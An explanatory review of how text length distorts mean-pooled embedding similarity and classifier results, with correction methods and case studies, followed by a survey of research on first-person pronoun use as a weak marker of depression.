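Adi and colleagues explain the shrinking norm by the way random values cancel when one averages them. The same reasoning shows what length does to cosines. Suppose that every token vector is the sum of a part m, common to all tokens in all texts, and noise that is independent from token to token. The noise averages zero and has a total variance of s², added up over all dimensions. The mean of n such vectors is m plus the mean of n noise terms, and the variance of that remaining noise is only s²/n. The squared norm of the embedding is therefore about |m|² + s²/n. The product of two texts' embeddings is about |m|², because independent noise contributes nothing on average. Dividing one by the other gives

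cos ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + s²/n)

With |m|² = 1 and s² = 4, the values are as follows.

| Tokens per text | Squared norm | Cosine between two texts | Cosine between a text and m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.004 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The texts in this example share only m, but two of them have a cosine of 0.96 if both are 100 tokens long. For texts of different lengths, the denominator becomes the product of the two norms. A text of 10 tokens and one of 100 then have a cosine of 0.83, which is higher than the cosine between two 10-token texts.

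How much length affects cosine depends on the size of m, the part the vectors have in common. Word2vec vectors centre roughly on zero, so m is small and the cosine between unrelated texts stays low at any length. Length then mainly affects the norm, which cosine ignores. Vectors from general models such as DeBERTa lie in a narrow region, so m can be much larger.

Whether a probe can detect length also depends on the type of probe. Before any rescaling, the expected embedding is m for texts of any length, and only the scatter around m changes with length. A linear probe can't detect that change, but a neural network like the one Adi and colleagues used can. Many encoders, however, rescale their embeddings to a norm of 1. Longer texts then lie measurably further along the direction of m, as the last column of the table shows, so a linear probe can detect length too. The correlations that Liu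 and Shu found between comment length and closeness to the average direction are what one would expect from this.

### Where the formula fails

Tokens in a real text are not independent draws. A text about chess is about chess from beginning to end, and an encoder that takes account of context will move all its token vectors in a similar direction. One can add this to the model by giving each text a part of its own, with variance c², which all its tokens share and which averaging cannot cancel:

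cos ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + c² + s²/n)

If c² is 0.5, the cosine rises from 0.53 at 10 tokens to 0.65 at 100, and never gets above 0.67. Length still has an effect, but unrelated texts no longer become nearly identical.

Modern similarity models seem to have a large shared part and little noise. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often mean pooling gives similar embeddings to texts whose tokens are spread out in different ways. Their score is

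(1 − d₁) × d₂

where d₁ is the distance between the two means and d₂ the distance between the two patterns of spread, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. A high score means that averaging has hidden a real difference. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, BERT averaged 0.396. Two encoders that other researchers had built from BERT by contrastive training, E5 and GTE, averaged 0.029 and 0.018. Hara and colleagues trace the improvement to token vectors that cluster tightly within each text, which in the formula means a small s². Averaging should therefore add less of a length effect in such encoders, although they did not test length directly. Nor does contrastive training guarantee the improvement. The score of one popular small encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, was 0.313, up from 0.242 for the model it started from.

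Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that the variety of a text's content matters more than its length. They lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts in three ways: by repeating the sentence, by adding the sentences that followed it, and by adding random sentences from the collection. With ten sentences per text, all three versions are about equally long. Repetition brought the embeddings somewhat closer together, consecutive sentences brought them closer still, and random sentences reduced the average distance about three times as much as repetition did.

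This fits the formula rather well. Random sentences add new, independent noise terms to average out. Repeating a sentence adds none, so pooling alone should leave the embedding unchanged, and the smaller effect of repetition must come from something else inside the encoder. In ordinary writing, though, longer texts usually contain more varied content, so length will still predict how close together embeddings are, even if variety causes most of the effect.

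Gao and colleagues also prove that pooling brings vectors closer on average, but for dot products the proof guarantees only a small reduction. That reduction is at most (1 − average similarity) divided by the number of texts, which is less than 0.001 for 1,000 texts with a positive average similarity. Cosine distances shrink much more, again because the norm falls.

Their other theorem describes what happens to the individual sentences. If k sentence vectors of norm 1 have an average cosine distance of C from one another, the average cosine between their pooled vector and the sentences is

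√(1 − C × (k − 1)/k)

For ten sentences with C = 0.4, this is 0.80. If C is 0.8, it drops to 0.53, and the text's embedding is not very close to any of its sentences. Real encoders don't pool finished sentence vectors. But when Gao and colleagues encoded 600 ten-sentence texts whole, the rank correlation between the variety of the sentences and their distance from the text's embedding was 0.88.

### Attention, position and truncation

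Averaging also happens inside the network. In each layer, attention replaces a token's vector with information from other tokens, using positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose one relevant token has an attention score of 3 and all the others have 0. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the relevant token gets 69% of the weight in a text of 10 tokens, 17% in one of 100 and 2% in one of 1,000. As the text gets longer, what each token receives gets closer to an equal average over all tokens, and the effect builds up from layer to layer.

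The embeddings of long texts end up crowded into a narrow region, which researchers call length-induced embedding collapse. Gao and colleagues report that earlier researchers attributed the collapse to attention, which they argued acts like a filter that smooths out differences between tokens, more strongly in long inputs. One remedy is to divide the attention scores by a temperature below 1. With a temperature of 0.5, the relevant token in the example would keep 80% of the weight at 100 tokens. Gao and colleagues consider the attention explanation incomplete, and their repetition experiment supports that view. But the two explanations are compatible, because attention could well be responsible for the part of the crowding that repetition alone produced.

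*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) studies how the outputs of attention vary less as inputs grow longer, so the model receives values unlike those it saw in training. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread, helped on two artificial lookup tasks when applied after attention. It reduced the shift in values but didn't eliminate it.

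Length can also enter the embedding more directly, through position information. BERT adds a position vector to each token's starting vector to mark its place in the text. The average of the position vectors for positions 1 to 10 differs from the average for positions 1 to 100, whatever the words are, and some of that difference may remain in the last layer. BERT also puts a marker token at each end of the input. If the embedding is an average that includes both markers, they make up 20% of a 10-token input and 2% of a 100-token one, a difference that even a linear probe could detect.

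Every encoder also has a maximum input, 512 tokens in BERT's case, and software usually cuts off the rest. Interviews of 600 and 6,000 tokens then both reach the network as 512 tokens, and their embeddings can't record the difference in length except through what was said in the first few minutes. A plot of an embedding feature against length may therefore go flat at the limit. (Cutting can also be useful, as when Liu and Shu shortened Reddit comments on purpose to test for length effects.)

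### More weight on the beginning

Encoders favour the start of a text, even though mean pooling gives all tokens equal weight. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) inserted "lorem ipsum" filler into documents and computed the cosine between the embeddings before and after. It grouped the encoders by how they represent position. Absolute encoders, such as BERT, add a position vector to each token vector. Rotary encoders rotate token vectors by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi encoders lower the attention between distant tokens. The cosines below are for filler that made up 20% of the content.

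| Position method | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 |

With every method, filler at the start of a text changed the embedding more than filler placed later. Lee and colleagues consider the ALiBi encoders the most robust, but one of the two is a general model without similarity training, so its high cosines are weaker evidence of robustness. Deletions also had a larger effect at the start. When they removed half of a document's sentences from the start, the median similarity to the original was 10.6% lower than when they removed half from the end.

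Writers often put the important things first, so an encoder could be right to favour the opening. To check this, Lee and colleagues embedded each sentence separately and used a regression to rebuild the document's embedding as a weighted sum of the sentence embeddings. The weighted sum explained 88% of the variance on average. The weights declined from the beginning of the document onwards, even after the researchers shuffled the sentences, so the order of the content can't be the whole explanation. The correlations between position and weight in the shuffled texts were small, from −0.08 to −0.13. Position therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in those weights, although a linear correlation would understate an advantage that belongs mostly to the first sentence.

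The cause is less certain. Lee and colleagues suspect truncation during training. Software cuts long texts at the end, so a model sees far more real tokens in early positions than in late ones. They did not test this by training a model without truncation. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reviews other proposed causes, including contrastive training on web documents that open with their main point. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) studied encoders that take their embedding from a token at the start of the input, and traced the bias to that token's attention patterns. Adjusting the attention at inference, without retraining, made the embeddings represent later segments more fairly. The immediate cause in those encoders is therefore attention, though truncated training may be why the attention developed that way.

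Averaging also cancels less noise when tokens have unequal weights. If the first 10 tokens of a 100-token text get half the total weight, the noise cancels only as well as in an even average of 36 tokens. In the simple formula, the cosine between two such texts would be 0.90 instead of 0.96. An interview's embedding could depend more on the first few answers than the interview's length suggests.

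### When a record of length helps and when it harms

Length is useful information for some embeddings to contain. SONAR, for example, is a multilingual autoencoder whose decoder reconstructs a text from its embedding alone. "He left" and "He got up and walked out of the room" mean nearly the same thing, but the decoder has to produce two words for one and nine for the other. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) computed SONAR embeddings for 790 short queries about images and correlated each dimension with the number of tokens. Dimension 654 had a correlation of −0.956, so a linear fit on that dimension alone explains 91% of the variance in length. The average absolute correlation for 100 random dimensions was 0.20.

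They take this as evidence that SONAR keeps length in a coordinate of its own. The evidence for that coordinate is strong, but many other dimensions also vary with length, or with something that goes along with it, such as how complicated the query is. The comparison figure is 0.20, whereas chance alone would produce an average absolute correlation of only about 0.03 with 790 unrelated texts. Deleting dimension 654 would therefore probably leave much of the length information in place.

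Zinkovich and colleagues warn that encoding length might make texts of different lengths look less similar in meaning than they are, although they did not measure how large the effect is. We can't infer its size from the correlation between dimension 654 and text length, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the dimension contributes 0.1% of the variance in the embeddings, it will barely affect the distance between two texts, however closely it tracks length, but at 10% it could change which texts count as neighbours.

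Repeating a text is a simple way to see the harm, since it changes the length but not the meaning. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) points out that repeating a document should not bring it closer to a search query, but reports that encoders represent the longer version as different in meaning. Of encoders trained with dot products and those trained with cosine similarity, one type favors longer texts and the other shorter ones, so a correction that helps one search engine could make another worse.

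## How much of a difference between groups of texts can length alone produce?

Most embeddings encode some information about length, so two groups of texts that differ in length are usually separable to some degree, even if they cover the same topics in the same style. The size of the effect varies widely. In one set of Reddit comments, length reproduced about four fifths of a reported trend in how alike people wrote, but almost none of the difference between left-wing and right-wing comments. The four tests below, listed roughly in order of strength, can measure the contribution of length.

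### Classifying by length alone

The simplest test is to classify the texts by word count alone, without the encoder. The resulting AUC shows how much separation length could produce. If the logarithm of length is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a gap of half a standard deviation between the two groups' average log lengths gives an AUC of 0.64, and a gap of a full standard deviation gives 0.76.

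Large differences in length between groups of texts are easy to find. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) compared students' written reflections with ones that language models produced for the same exercise. The students' texts averaged 440 characters, and the models' averaged between 1,578 and 2,329, depending on the setup. According to the study, length is one signal that a detector of machine-written text could exploit. A classifier that used only length would show how well it separates the two groups.

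Subtracting the length-only AUC from the encoder's AUC doesn't measure the contribution of content, because AUCs don't add up. Two independent cues that each give an AUC of 0.70 give only about 0.77 together (again assuming bell curves). So if length alone scores 0.70 and the encoder scores 0.77, the encoder may well be using another cue as informative as length.

Word count can also separate groups that have the same average length. If one group writes very short and very long texts and the other writes medium ones, ranking by word count gives an AUC near 0.5, but a classifier that uses length bands will do much better. A high length-only AUC is only evidence that the classifier trained on embeddings could be using length, since it may be using something else.

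### Comparing texts of equal length

To hold length constant, researchers can match each text in one group with a text of similar length in the other, or sort all the texts into length bands and compare the groups within each band.

The bands have to be narrow, because the groups can still differ in length within a wide band. Suppose we split the six invented texts from the AUC example at 100 words. The shorter band contains a depressed speaker with 90 words and two others with 80 and 60. The longer band contains depressed speakers with 220 and 180 words and another speaker with 150. The classifier's AUC rises from 0.89 overall to 1 in each band, but this doesn't show that length was irrelevant. The depressed speakers still have the longer texts within each band, so word count alone also gives an AUC of 1. We could detect this by running the length-only classifier inside each band.

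Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, used five bands, with cuts at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, to correct an average cosine between comments. The corrected measure is

H = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅) / 5

where each h is the average cosine between pairs of comments within one band. Because every band has equal weight, a month with more short comments doesn't change H merely by changing the mix. Some dependence on length remained. For right-wing users of one forum, monthly H still correlated with average length at 0.60, mostly because both declined over the years. The correlation was 0.05 after Liu removed the trends. For left-wing users of the same forum it was still 0.42.

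Matching is stricter, but it discards data. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength, which removes much of the data at the high and low ends, so the model is trained on a narrower range of people. Matching on many features at once can even make the groups less alike. Liu used 14 characteristics to match 25 right-wing user labels, such as "Social Conservative", to their nearest equivalents among 31 left-wing labels. Matching left the groups further apart on nine of the 14 characteristics, and Liu gives the result little weight.

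### Subtracting what length predicts

Residualisation keeps all the texts and adjusts their embeddings. For each dimension, a regression on length finds a constant a and a slope b. The adjusted value is what the regression leaves unexplained:

x̃ = x − (a + b × length), where b = cov(x, length) / var(length)

x̃ has zero correlation with length across the texts used to fit the regression. The regression should use only the training texts, because otherwise information from the test texts will get into the model. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) recommends this for any such correction.

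A related method, *LEACE* (2023), finds the smallest change to the embeddings that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a feature. Once fitted, it can be applied to an embedding without knowing the text's length. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove information about language and source from document embeddings. In one multilingual search task, the share of documents whose counterpart in another language ranked first rose from 0.18 to 0.83.

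These methods remove only information that a linear formula can pick up. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) erased information about language from the embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian. A linear probe's AUC for language dropped from 0.999 to 0.577, but a small neural network still reached 0.923.

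They did not test length, but there is reason to expect the same problem. In the simple averaging model, length changes the scatter of the unrescaled embeddings but not their average, so the slope b is about zero in every dimension and residualisation changes almost nothing. Using the logarithm of length wouldn't help. Researchers who report residualised embeddings should therefore check them with a nonlinear probe for length.

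Residualisation can also remove too much. Suppose a dimension records only the diagnosis, with 1 for each depressed speaker and 0 for the others. In the six invented texts, the depressed speakers use 67 more words on average, and a regression of this dimension on length has a slope of 0.005 per word. Subtracting the regression's prediction reduces the gap between the groups from 1 to 0.67, so the dimension loses a third of its signal even though it doesn't measure length. In general, the share lost equals the squared correlation between length and group membership. Estimating the slope within each group avoids this, because the dimension doesn't vary within a group and so its slope is zero.

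In this example, the correction also adds information about length to a dimension that had none. The dimension took two values before the subtraction and takes six after it, one for each length. *Confound-leakage* (2022) describes this problem in medical prediction, where nonlinear models can use such traces of the confounding variable and appear to improve after the correction. One check is to shuffle the features among the people, apply the correction and see whether the model still predicts better than chance.

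### Replacing every text with a random one

In a placebo test, the researcher replaces each text with a random text of about the same length from the whole collection, keeps the original group labels and dates, and repeats the analysis. Any result that reappears comes from length or from something correlated with it. The test doesn't assume that length has a linear effect, and it requires no new encoding because every replacement already has an embedding.

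Liu and Shu used a placebo to find out why conservatives on Reddit had seemed to start writing more alike. They analysed 6.06 million comments posted from 2019 to 2025 in two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Among right-wing users of the conservative forum, the average cosine similarity between comments had fallen until 2022 and then levelled off. Liu had originally interpreted this as a break towards uniformity after the release of ChatGPT. But these users' comments had also become shorter, falling from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, after which their length stabilised. A straight line fitted to the years of decline keeps going down, so a series that levels off ends up above the line and looks as if it has jumped.

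To measure how length affects the cosine, Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, the encoder behind the original finding, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the size of the reported break. BGE has similarity training, but its average rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612, so such training evidently doesn't guarantee protection against length effects. Only mpnet's average was nearly flat, staying between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady direction.

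The placebo test used a sample of 915,225 comments and was repeated fifty times. For right-wing users of the conservative forum, the placebo series correlated with the real one at 0.97. The reported asymmetry is the jump among these users minus the jump among left-wing users of the liberal forum. It was 0.0089 in the real data and averaged 0.0072 in the placebo, so length reproduced 81% of it. The asymmetry was statistically significant in 58% of the placebo runs.

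The placebo used real comments, and people may say different things in short comments than in long ones. So Liu and Shu also ran a simulation. They cut 8,000 long comments to match the lengths of each group's comments in each month, so that topics and authors differed only by chance. The simulation reproduced 78% of the asymmetry. This is close to the placebo figure, which suggests that length itself, rather than what people say in short comments, accounts for most of the asymmetry.

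A placebo for a comparison of depressed and other speakers would need more care. If most of the long texts in the collection come from depressed speakers, a random long replacement will probably come from one too, so the placebo will retain some of the effect of depression. Drawing replacements equally from both groups at each length, or from an unrelated collection, would solve this.

When Liu and Shu computed the cosines within length bands, the asymmetry fell from 3.96 standard deviations of the monthly series to 1.09 with DeBERTa, 0.44 with BGE and 0.08 with mpnet. None of these values, even DeBERTa's, is distinguishable from zero, so the main fault in the original analysis was how it handled length.

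This removes the original evidence for an asymmetry, but it is weak evidence that no asymmetry exists. Liu calculates that the corrected comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the 2.38 that the original measure gave on a roughly comparable scale. The test on right-wing users alone provides better evidence, because it could detect a jump about half as large as the one originally claimed.

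The original analysis also drew support from word entropy, a readable feature that measures how varied and evenly distributed the words in a comment are. Its spread across comments had narrowed more than twice as much on the right as on the left. But entropy depends heavily on length, and its monthly spread correlated with the spread of comment lengths at 0.98 on the right and 0.96 on the left. Within length bands, the spread of entropy narrowed equally in both camps. When an encoder and a readable feature both depend on length, their agreement therefore does little to confirm a finding.

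### Longer answers and a reversed effect

Liu and Shu repeated the test on 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange sites. On the two largest technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, the average cosine with DeBERTa rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after November 2022, which would be consistent with ChatGPT making answers more alike. The placebo rose even more, by 1.9 on Super User and 2.1 on Unix & Linux. The artifact came from answers getting longer, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux, whereas on Reddit it came from comments that had stopped getting shorter.

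The effect of length also differed between encoders and platforms. BGE's cosines rose steeply with length on Reddit but were nearly flat on Stack Exchange, while mpnet's fell with length up to about 40 words. A researcher therefore can't predict the direction of the bias just from knowing which encoder was used.

Many studies could have this problem. Liu and Shu found 31 studies that measure uniformity with embeddings, 12 of which compare periods. As far as they could verify, none of those 12 adjusted the similarity itself for length.

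When embeddings crowd into a narrow region, researchers commonly centre them by subtracting the average embedding from each one, and often then rescale them to a norm of 1. Liu and Shu tested this on 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers received an idea from a language model. Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with AI help were more alike. Unadjusted embeddings from all three encoders gave the same result. After centring and rescaling, the stories with AI help were less alike under all three encoders, with effects between −0.23 and −0.39 standard deviations.

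The reversal comes from the rescaling. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left them with short vectors, and rescaling magnifies small differences between short vectors. Suppose two such stories end up at (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and two others at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The first pair is 0.14 apart and the second pair is 1 apart. But cosine similarity depends only on direction, so it is 0 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, which makes the closer pair look less similar.

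Measuring each story's squared distance to the average of the other stories in its condition avoids this, and recovered the published effect. Length also contributed to the effect, because the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17% longer. With length controlled, an effect of 0.21 standard deviations remained under DeBERTa, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.06).

### Left and right were separable at equal lengths

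Length had a very different role when Liu and Shu tested whether a classifier could tell left-wing comments from right-wing ones. In the conservative forum, word count alone gave an AUC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Embeddings with length projected out gave 0.69 in 2019 and 0.57 in 2022. In the liberal forum, the AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

These results are consistent with the placebo's 81% because the two analyses compare different things. The similarity trend compares a group with itself over time, and the right-wing users' comments had become 44% shorter. The classifier compares the two camps, whose comments were similar in length. The same encoder can therefore produce a length artifact in one analysis and a difference unrelated to length in another, even on the same comments.

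The decline in AUC also seems real. Within length bands, the squared distance between the average left-wing and right-wing embeddings in the conservative forum fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. A placebo that kept each camp's lengths never produced a distance above 0.001. So the camps became more alike, but mostly before ChatGPT was released. Liu and Shu did not test the cause. Ruling out length also doesn't identify what the classifier found in 2019, which could be opinions, favourite topics or the habits of a few prolific users.

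### Fake news with a length gap

In an Urdu news dataset called Ax-to-Grind, the fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) trained a multilingual encoder on this dataset and tested it on another Urdu dataset, Notri-Fact, whose fake and real articles both average 160 to 170 words. The classifier labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, although only half were. A classifier trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind did much better, labelling 77% of the articles correctly.

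Haroon concludes that the classifier had learned to treat long articles as fake. The results are consistent with this, since nearly every article in the second dataset is long by the standards of the first. But this is an inference, and the one direct test of length doesn't support it strongly. Haroon cut the Ax-to-Grind articles to at most 50 words, then retrained and tested on that dataset. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. However, a classifier could still use length after the cut, because many fake articles would be exactly 50 words long while most real ones are presumably shorter. Haroon also did not repeat the failed transfer to Notri-Fact with the shortened articles.

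Transfer between two English datasets collapsed in a similar way, which makes length a less certain explanation. The fake articles in that training set were only about 30% longer, and the articles averaged 1,127 tokens but were cut to at most 256 for the encoder, which must have removed most of the length difference. Differences in topic, source or style between datasets can evidently produce the same failure. A better test would be to cut the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words and run the original classifier on them. If length was the cause, many of the predictions should switch from fake to real.

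### Length in a probe for sound methodology

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, could test for length better because they wrote the texts themselves. They gave language models invented workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions one source described a suitable method, and in others it used technical jargon that did not fit the task. They trained a probe on the internal vectors of OLMo, an open language model, to tell these versions apart in one field, then tested it on another. Its average AUC across fields was 0.92.

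The chats with misapplied jargon were slightly shorter in every field, so Pradhan and Goley also trained a classifier on length alone.

| Field | Tokens, suitable method | Tokens, misapplied jargon | AUC from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 384 | 379 | 0.49 |
| Marketing | 444 | 418 | 0.85 |
| Public health | 479 | 438 | 0.94 |

Length alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.81, but it was useless in one field and nearly sufficient in another. In public health, a length difference of about 9% gave an AUC of 0.94 because the texts came from templates and otherwise varied little in length. The same difference would hardly distinguish two groups of natural interviews.

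After Pradhan and Goley projected out the direction that predicts length, the probe's average AUC across fields fell from 0.92 to 0.79. They conclude that the vectors encode substantial information beyond length. The venture capital results support this most clearly. Length could not separate the versions in that field, but probes trained on the other two fields still scored 0.91 and 0.73 there after the correction.

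The drop of 0.13 is harder to interpret. Probes trained on venture capital had little chance to learn a length cue, yet they lost more than most, falling from 0.98 to 0.80 on marketing and from 0.93 to 0.72 on public health. The removed direction may therefore have contained some information about methodology as well as length. It would also help to know how well a length-only classifier transfers between fields, since the 0.81 comes from training and testing within the same field. In a transfer test of this kind, a classifier based on jargon density alone averaged 0.33, worse than guessing, because the suitable descriptions had less jargon in two fields and more in the third.

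### When length is part of what is being measured

These corrections can remove a real difference between groups, because length is sometimes part of what distinguishes them. *Automatic language analysis identifies and predicts schizophrenia in first-episode of psychosis* notes that low verbal output, or "poverty of speech", is one of the recognised language features of schizophrenia. A classifier that separates patients from healthy speakers partly by how little they say is therefore using a symptom. Removing length would make it worse at detecting the condition, and the lower AUC would not be evidence against the original result.

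Researchers have argued for years about how much length alone affects essay grades. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) discusses studies in which length mostly correlates with human ratings at 0.50 to 0.70. In one study, word count and its square explained 53% of the variance in ratings. Raters may be biased towards long essays, but longer essays may also be better, because an argument takes some space to develop and writing more in a fixed time may be a sign of fluency, especially in a foreign language.

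Fleckenstein and colleagues analysed 2,389 English essays by students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to write. Length predicted the expert ratings even after the researchers controlled for English proficiency, and they regard this as a possible sign of bias. However, they measured proficiency by grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' own view of their writing. None of these is a direct test of writing, so the remaining effect of length could still reflect writing skill.

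Fan and colleagues raise the same issue for embeddings. Their method removes everything that varies linearly with the unwanted feature, so it can also distort the content if the two are related. The risk was small for their court summaries, because a German and a French summary of one case have the same content, but long and short interviews usually differ in content.

Length can also be a consequence of the thing under study. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) removed a direction associated with empathy from Gemma, a Google language model, and the model's replies became about 34 words shorter. GPT-4, which favoured longer replies, rated them lower on one kind of empathy, but most of that drop disappeared after an adjustment for length and prompt. A separate classifier that did not favour longer replies still showed a drop. If the replies became less empathetic partly by becoming shorter,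 the adjustment removed part of a real effect.

Whether to correct for length therefore depends on why the lengths differ. If the interviewer asked the depressed speakers more questions, correcting for length makes sense. If everyone got the same questions and the depressed speakers gave longer answers, the length may be part of how they talk. Researchers can often tell which happened from a record of the interviews, but not from the embeddings. When the cause is unclear, they can report the AUC from length alone, along with the AUC with and without the correction, so that readers can see how much the correction changes the result.

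## What do pronoun counts reveal, and do encoders capture more than the count?

Depressed people say "I" slightly more often than other people. The difference is too small to show whether a particular person is depressed, and it varies with the speaker, language and topic. An encoder provides more information than the count because its vector for each "I" also reflects the words around it. In one small study of therapy messages, these vectors predicted depression better than pronoun counts did, but the improvement may not have come from how the clients used the pronouns.

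### Why psychologists count pronouns

The physician Walter Weintraub spent a decade counting words by hand in political speeches and medical interviews. He found that depression was reliably linked to words such as "I", "me" and "my" (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010, *The Psychological Meaning of Words*). LIWC later automated such counts.

Part of the appeal of pronouns is that they are so common. Chung and Pennebaker (2007), in *The Psychological Functions of Function Words*, note that an English speaker knows well over 100,000 words, of which fewer than 400 are function words, yet those few make up more than half of daily speech. "I" was the most frequent word in their archive of 67 million words. A page of text may contain no word for sadness at all, but it will usually contain some pronouns, whatever its topic. Speakers also have almost no control over these words and hardly remember using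 them, so pronouns are harder to manage than answers to a questionnaire. (The same habits make function words useful for identifying authors.)

The usual explanation for the link between "I" and depression is self-focused attention. Chung and Pennebaker interpret each "I" as a moment of attention to oneself, and depressed people seem to have more of these moments. The words probably reflect the state of mind rather than produce it, since experiments that made people use particular pronouns did not change how they thought or felt. Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues report in *The story of "I" tracking* that the correlation between saying "I" and narcissism is near zero in larger samples, although small early studies supported the popular idea that people who keep saying "I" are narcissists.

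### How strong the link with depression is

Rude, Gortner and Pennebaker (2004) studied essays that college students wrote about coming to college. Currently depressed students used more first-person singular pronouns than students who had never been depressed. Chung and Pennebaker report that pronouns were a better marker of depression in these essays than negative emotion words.

Later research confirmed the link but found it weak. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from 3,758 people. The overall correlation was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16), so pronoun use accounts for less than 2% of the variance in depression. In a sample where half the people were depressed, a correlation of 0.13 between pronoun rate and being depressed would correspond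 to an AUC of about 0.57 for ranking people by pronoun rate. Another meta-analysis, *Linguistic features in depression*, found a gap in pronoun use of 0.44 standard deviations between depressed people and healthy controls, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62.

In *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2018), the psychologists Allison Tackman, Matthias Mehl and colleagues examined when depression is linked to the use of first-person singular pronouns. They registered their analysis in advance and pooled data on 4,754 people from six labs in the United States and Germany. The correlation was 0.10, with little difference between men and women. It held for "I" and "me" but not for "my". Tackman and Mehl suggest in Blue (2018), *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress*, that "my" draws attention to something or someone else, as in "my sister".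 LIWC puts all three words in one category, which may dilute the signal.

The same data suggest that the marker isn't specific to depression. Negative emotionality, a tendency to become anxious, angry or upset easily, showed a similar pattern. Controlling for it substantially weakened the link between depression and pronouns, but controlling for depression didn't do the same to the link with negative emotionality. A classifier that identifies depressed speakers by their pronouns may therefore also pick out people who are anxious but not depressed.

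### Black and White Americans

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans. Half were Black and half were White, with similar ages and genders in each group. All had filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. More severe depression went with more frequent use of "I" among White users but not among Black users.

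Rai and colleagues found that the use of "I" varied by a similar amount in both groups, so too little variation among Black users doesn't explain why no link to depression appeared for them. Black users also said "I" more often overall, so a screening program with a single cutoff for everyone would flag more of them, whether or not they were depressed. Edwards and Holtzman had described the marker as useful across demographic groups after finding no difference by gender, but that now looks doubtful for race.

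The researchers then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from either readable features (words and short phrases, LIWC categories and topics) or BERT embeddings. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Features | Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Readable | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
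| BERT | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

Training on Black users' own posts did not help, so the problem isn't only that most training data come from White people. Switching to an encoder didn't help either. Perhaps depression shows up in tone of voice or speech rate among Black Americans, as Rai and colleagues suggest, or in words that neither model could learn from so few people. They also argue that matching people on age and gender rules out other explanations. That seems too strong, because people of the same age and gender can still use Facebook for different purposes, which affects how often they write "I".

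### Pronouns in the doctor's office

The studies above mostly used essays, posts and research tasks. In *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary conversations. They transcribed 1,108 primary-care visits recorded in an earlier trial around Seattle between 2002 and 2006. They counted the 253 patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed.

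The table shows the average percentage of words that were first-person singular pronouns. The t statistic is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and it is negative when the rate is higher in the depressed group.

| Whose words | Not depressed | Depressed | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6.53 | 6.92 | −3.04 |
| Clinicians | 5.52 | 5.80 | −2.44 |
| Both together | 5.59 | 6.27 | −6.54 |

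Depressed patients used about four more first-person singular pronouns per 1,000 words. The gap is 0.22 standard deviations, or an AUC of about 0.56, which is close to what one would expect from Edwards and Holtzman's meta-analysis.

The clinicians' result is more surprising, because they weren't the ones with depression. Chen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians unconsciously adapted to their patients' way of speaking. Clinicians may also say things like "I'd like to try a different dose" more often in visits with depressed patients. Software assigned the words to speakers, so some of the patients' words may have been attributed to the clinicians. The evidence is also weak, since a t of −2.44 has a p-value of about 0.015. That would not remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across 100 LIWC categories, because only eight of them passed the usual threshold.

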